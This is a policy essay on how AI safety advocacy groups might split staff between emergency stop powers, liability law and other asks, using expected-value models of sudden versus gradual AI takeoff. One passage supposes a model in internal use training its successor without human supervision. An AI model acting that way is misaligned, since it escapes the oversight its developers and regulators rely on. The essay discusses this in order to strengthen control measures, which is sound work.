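On 16 September 2026, while senators were negotiating an AI safety bill, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's party leaders. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies, mandatory independent evaluation of models before both release and internal deployment, and a federal minimum that states may exceed (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The signatories include AI safety groups such as Encode and the Future of Life Institute, but also Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies. Five people signed in their own names, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Malo Bourgon of MIRI, who both want far more than the letter's requests.

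The letter omits stop orders, shutdown capacity and licensing, but it also omits liability and incident reporting, so the coalition wasn't simply favouring measures for a gradual takeoff. A coalition this broad can probably agree on only a few things, and the letter describes its requests as a minimum. The Senate draft already included a power to block releases. At least two signatories had backed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

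The omission could still matter. Suppose Congress passed exactly what the letter asks for, and an evaluator found that a model in internal use was training its successor without supervision. Unless the new standards happened to forbid this, no official would have clear authority to stop it. Of the letter's requests, evaluating models before internal deployment would help most in a sudden takeoff, but it needs to be paired with the power to order a stop.

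Groups that want a halt ask for something much simpler. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a global prohibition on superintelligence. It says it doesn't support policies that fail to address extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres. But it backed the AI Kill Switch Act, so it will accept a partial measure that addresses loss of control. MIRI (2025) describes its governance work as figuring out in detail how to halt superintelligence and taking the results to policymakers.

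The bill closest to their position is the permanent ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed in September. It would also pause advanced AI until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders was still pressing for it on the Senate floor after the midterms (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*).

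The bill defines superintelligence broadly. Its definition, as summarized by Sanders's office in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Takeoff starts at roughly that level, and a lawyer could argue that the best models of 2026 already qualify. A ban that held worldwide would therefore prevent a takeoff at any speed. Its supporters don't need to predict whether takeoff would be sudden or gradual, but they do need to think they can get the ban passed.

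### What safety groups can spend

*Advocacy capacity* is the staff time, money, expertise, access and credibility that a group can use for policy asks. Companies have far more money than advocacy groups. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% on a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). AI companies and their leaders also gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

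These sums overstate the opposition to safety laws. Some of the companies favour more oversight, and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists safety standards among the subjects of Anthropic's lobbying. A lot of AI lobbying is also about other subjects, such as data centres. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* found more than 400 lobbyists working on data centres in 2025, up from 68 in 2022.

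Figures for safety groups are less complete. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* (2026) puts that group's federal lobbying at about $420,000 in 2025, though the site's automated check couldn't confirm the number. If it's right, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together now spend that much on lobbying about every five days. Some safety groups have much more money than this suggests. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports gifts of $10 million and $2.9 million. But that money also pays for research and communications, and US tax law limits how much a charity can spend on lobbying.

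A small team can still reach many legislators. In Britain, about three full-time ControlAI advisers got 125 members of the national and devolved legislatures to sign a statement on extinction risk within sixteen months, or roughly one signature per adviser every twelve days, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (2026). They started with no contacts and held more than 160 meetings. The study ranks this among the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British history and recommends more funding. However, it relies on ControlAI's own records, and a signature doesn't commit anyone to vote for a bill. In the United States, ControlAI had briefed more than 90 congressional offices by March (ControlAI, 2026).

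A small group can get meetings without spending much, but it can't outspend a company that seriously opposes it. It probably does best working on clauses that matter a lot for safety but have little effect on anyone's revenue, such as a shorter reporting deadline.

### Should advocates copy the researchers?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord advise aiming early safety research at fast takeoffs, because a slow takeoff would eventually attract so much more research that today's work would be a small part of the total.

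A simple model shows how strong this argument is. Suppose the benefit of research grows with the logarithm of the total hours spent on it, so doubling the hours halves the value of an extra hour. If a slow takeoff brings 100 times as much work, an hour spent preparing for it is worth a hundredth as much as an hour spent preparing for a fast one. Research on fast takeoffs is then the better choice if the chance of one is above about 1%.

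A reader of the essay asked whether its advice still holds if a fast takeoff is nearly hopeless, since extra work would then achieve little. The reply was that this possibility justifies a modest adjustment, because nobody has a robust argument about how hard the problem is.

In a gradual takeoff, many more people will eventually lobby for standards and liability, so a memo written in 2027 may make little difference. In a sudden takeoff, almost all the advocacy that matters will have happened before it begins.

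But advocates, unlike most researchers, have opponents. If the safety lobby grows a hundredfold and the industry lobby grows with it, legislators won't necessarily become easier to persuade. Early laws also have lasting effects. New York and Illinois built on California's model, and a bad federal clause could block better state laws for years. An hour of early advocacy on measures for a gradual takeoff may therefore be worth a tenth as much as an hour on measures for a sudden one, rather than a hundredth. At a tenth, emergency work is the better use of time only if the group puts the chance of a sudden takeoff above 9%. Unneeded emergency powers also carry a risk that irrelevant research papers don't, because an official may abuse them.

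Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warn against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, because the strategy may affect the speed. The warning applies even more to advocates, who are trying to change what developers may do. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% in a sudden takeoff and 10% in a gradual one, and a rule on internal deployment cuts the chance of a sudden takeoff from 40% to 35%. The total risk falls from 18% to 17%. A group that had assumed a sudden takeoff would overlook this benefit.

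Advocacy can also make takeoff faster. Cotton-Barratt and Ord feared that emphasizing recursive self-improvement might encourage people to build it. If an advocate tells senators that the first country to automate AI research will leave all others behind, they may push for their country to get there first instead of ordering a stop.

The opposite view is that effort should go where it has time to work. If a campaign for audits takes three and a half years, the audits could come too late for a sudden takeoff but still cover most of a gradual one. This is a good argument against spending scarce staff on slow measures for a sudden takeoff that may come soon, but a weak one against seeking a stop order, which an official could use as soon as it became law.

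### More research or more advocacy?

A group also has to decide how many of its staff should study policy and how many should talk to legislators. One advocate used public staff pages to count the people working on American AI governance in 2025, and found about 200 full-time researchers and 56 advocates. The imbalance is probably real, though the line between the two jobs is blurry and he had an interest in the conclusion because he ran an advocacy group that was short of money.

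The argument for moving people into advocacy is that research helps only through the people who use it. Suppose one more researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 56 advocates, the researcher adds about as much as half an advocate would, so hiring another advocate would do more. The researcher would add as much as two advocates if there were 200.

Supporters of the shift add that companies' main problem is bad incentives, which another paper won't change. They also argue that waiting doesn't avoid opposition, because the industry's lobbyists are already in Washington, and that people learn to lobby mostly by doing it.

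A common objection is that advocates might succeed in passing the wrong law. This is a reasonable concern for emergency powers, which could do serious damage if Congress drafts them badly. The way to prevent that is to read bills closely, rather than develop another general theory of AI governance. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover a model that a company uses only internally. A good lawyer can find that problem in a few days, but fixing it takes someone the sponsors will listen to. A group of ten probably needs two people who can draft legislation and a larger number who can get lawmakers to read it.

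### Two asks in numbers

An example with invented values shows what the choice between asks depends on. The values measure how much each law would help, and the −1 reflects the risk that officials abuse an emergency power they never needed.

| Ask | Value if takeoff is sudden | Value if takeoff is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | 10 | −1 |
| Liability law | 1 | 4 |

If the chance of a sudden takeoff is *p*, the emergency power has an expected value of 10*p* − (1 − *p*), or 11*p* − 1. The liability law has an expected value of *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. These are equal when *p* is 5/14, about 36%. If the group's effort would raise either law's chance of passing by the same amount, the emergency power is the better choice above 36% and the liability law is better below it. Below about 9%, the emergency power would do more harm than good in expectation.

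A month of work may not raise both measures' chances of passing equally. If it adds one percentage point for the emergency power and two for the liability law, the threshold becomes 53%. The threshold also depends on other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Emergency power is the better ask above |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Effort moves the emergency power half as much as the liability law | 53% |
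| Effort moves it twice as much | 24% |
| Expiry dates and hearings remove the cost of abuse if takeoff is gradual | 31% |
| Abuse costs 4 instead of 1 if takeoff is gradual | 47% |
| There is only an even chance of passing the power before a sudden takeoff | 56% |

A group's ability to influence a measure matters about as much as its takeoff forecast. Two people who agree that the chance of a sudden takeoff is 40% can disagree about which measure to ask for because one of them knows a committee chair. Influence is also easier to assess than takeoff speed. A group can ask three congressional offices what would change their position, but it can't find out from meetings when AI research will become fully automatic.

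The same calculation applies to a ban. At a 40% chance of sudden takeoff, the emergency power has an expected value of 3.4. A ban worth 50 at either speed would be a better ask if the same effort raised its chance of passing by at least 7% as much as it raised the emergency power's. Someone who thinks stop orders and audits can't prevent extinction would give them values near zero, and would press for a ban even if effort barely raised its chance of passing. Halt groups and the September coalition probably disagree more about these values than about the speed of takeoff.

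### From one ask to a mix

It would be silly for a group to follow the example literally, putting everyone on one ask and moving them all if its forecast went from 35% to 37%, mainly because each person added to a campaign contributes less. Once the first person has read the bill and met the sponsors, an eighth mostly attends meetings that somebody else could have handled.

Suppose that the effect on a law's chances grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, so that four people achieve twice as much as one. In that case, the best split of ten people changes gradually.

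| Chance of sudden takeoff | People on the emergency power, if effort moves both laws equally | People on it, if effort moves it half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 30% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 7.6 | 4.5 |
| 60% | 8.7 | 6.2 |

A group with a forecast of 40% would assign six people to the emergency power and four to liability, and it wouldn't have to reorganise after every small change in the forecast. The smallest numbers in the table are misleading, though, because a third of a person can't run a campaign. Below some minimum, the group should drop the ask or leave it to somebody else.

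The group should start with more than six people on the emergency power, because each month without one adds to the risk that a sudden takeoff begins first. A liability law can come later, and existing negligence law provides some protection in the meantime. Once Congress has passed or clearly rejected the emergency power, the group should move some of those people to liability.

### Ten people over two years

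In practice, a group would ask for more than two measures. For example, a group with ten staff might put the chance of a sudden takeoff at 40% and plan for 2027 and 2028. Two people run the group and raise money, which leaves eight for advocacy. The division below applies the same reasoning, but by judgement rather than by formula.

| Work | January–June 2027 | July–December 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
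| Emergency power, with court deadlines and faster incident reports | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rule that new data centres must be able to stop training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Official access to models in internal use, expert testers, whistleblower protection | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Liability and standards | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Drafts and contacts for use after a crisis | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The emergency power gets the most people at the start because sponsors have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, and changing a clause is easiest before they do. The group doesn't need its own bill. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the outgoing Congress, and another would mostly compete for the same committee staff. If three people held meetings at the rate of ControlAI's British advisers, they would manage about 60 in six months. That is enough to see every member of a large committee once, but not often, so they should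 concentrate on the sponsors and the committee staff.

Only one person works on the data centre rule, but they start in the first month because each year of delay adds more buildings to refit. A third person joins the work on access, testers and whistleblower protection in the second half of 2027, when committees may start combining proposals into one bill.

In 2027 the only job of the person on liability is to read every clause that overrides state law and make sure injured people can still sue. Two more people join in 2028, and much of their work would be in state legislatures, because Congress usually gets less done in the months before a presidential election and states can pass their own liability laws.

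### When to move people

The group should decide in advance what would change its plan, because staff who have worked on a bill for a year will find reasons to continue. Suppose it puts the chance of a sudden takeoff at 40% and then sees a sign that is twice as likely before a sudden takeoff as before a gradual one. The odds go from 2:3 to 4:3, so the chance rises to 57%. Under the square-root rule, the emergency power's share rises from six people in ten to more than eight in ten. If the sign is instead half as likely before a sudden takeoff, the chance falls to 25% and the share falls to about two people in ten.

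Several signs would point towards a sudden takeoff:

- METR's doubling time for task horizons falls from 3.6 months towards two.
- Frontier developers finish new models at shorter and shorter intervals, including models they don't release.
- Models start to choose research directions better than good researchers do, which in early 2026 they mostly couldn't.

The group should move people to liability and standards sooner if horizons grow more slowly for a year, or if outside evaluators with access to a company's data find that chips or human review are holding research back.

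Most of this evidence is inside the companies. An advocacy group can't count unreleased models, so, like officials, it depends on evaluators and whistleblowers for the information it needs to plan. This is another reason to keep staff working on evaluators' access and whistleblower protection, whatever the forecast.

Strong signs of a sudden takeoff may also come too late for new legislation. If new models begin to arrive monthly and no stop order exists, five more campaigners might help pass an emergency bill in a frightened Congress, but they would probably do more by getting officials to use their existing powers. They could bring engineers to the Commerce Department or help a whistleblower reach the right office. A group should therefore act early on weak signs instead of waiting for certainty.

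The group should also reassign staff in response to political events. Once a stop order becomes law, one person can follow how the department prepares to use it, and the others can move to other work. If officials use such a power to punish a critic, as one federal court found they had done to Anthropic, the group should give more weight to the harm from abuse in its calculation. The staff working on the emergency power should then spend more time on safeguards.

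### Within one group or between several?

The September letter has the support of 20 organisations, so a group of ten is not the only one choosing what to work on. Safety depends on the total effort on each ask, not on whether each group has a balanced portfolio. Suppose 40 people already work on standards and one works on the data centre rule, and the two asks are equally valuable. Under the square-root rule, the next person would add about five times as much value by working on the data centre rule as by working on standards.

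Specialising also helps a group stay consistent. ControlAI can talk bluntly about extinction because it isn't bargaining over audit schedules at the same time. A group that is negotiating with Republicans over preemption can't easily call the resulting bill hopeless. If one organisation did both, legislators would wonder which position it really held.

Specialising has costs, though. A group that works only on emergency powers will attract staff and donors who expect a sudden takeoff, and may be slow to notice evidence against one. Specialising also makes it slower to shift effort, because moving money between organisations can take a year, while one office can reassign ten people in a week. Each measure needs more than one group behind it, because legislators are more likely to take it seriously after hearing it from several groups that normally disagree.

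Critics can attack advocacy groups for coordinating. Encode and the Secure AI Project, another signatory of the letter, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in January 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* cites this as one sign that the two groups are entangled. Groups that divide work between them would do well to say so openly, and to keep separate staff and their own reasons for their positions.

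When several groups divide the work, AI safety groups should probably take on more of the emergency work than the ten-person plan does. Consumer organisations and injured people's lawyers will push for liability even if they have no interest in takeoff, because it also covers chatbots and faulty products. Few groups outside AI safety have a reason to spend two years on a stop order for a model that no customer has used, or on a shutdown rule for new data centres. If a consumer group agreed to lead on liability, the ten-person group could keep one person to read the preemption clauses and, in 2028, move the other two to the data centre rule.
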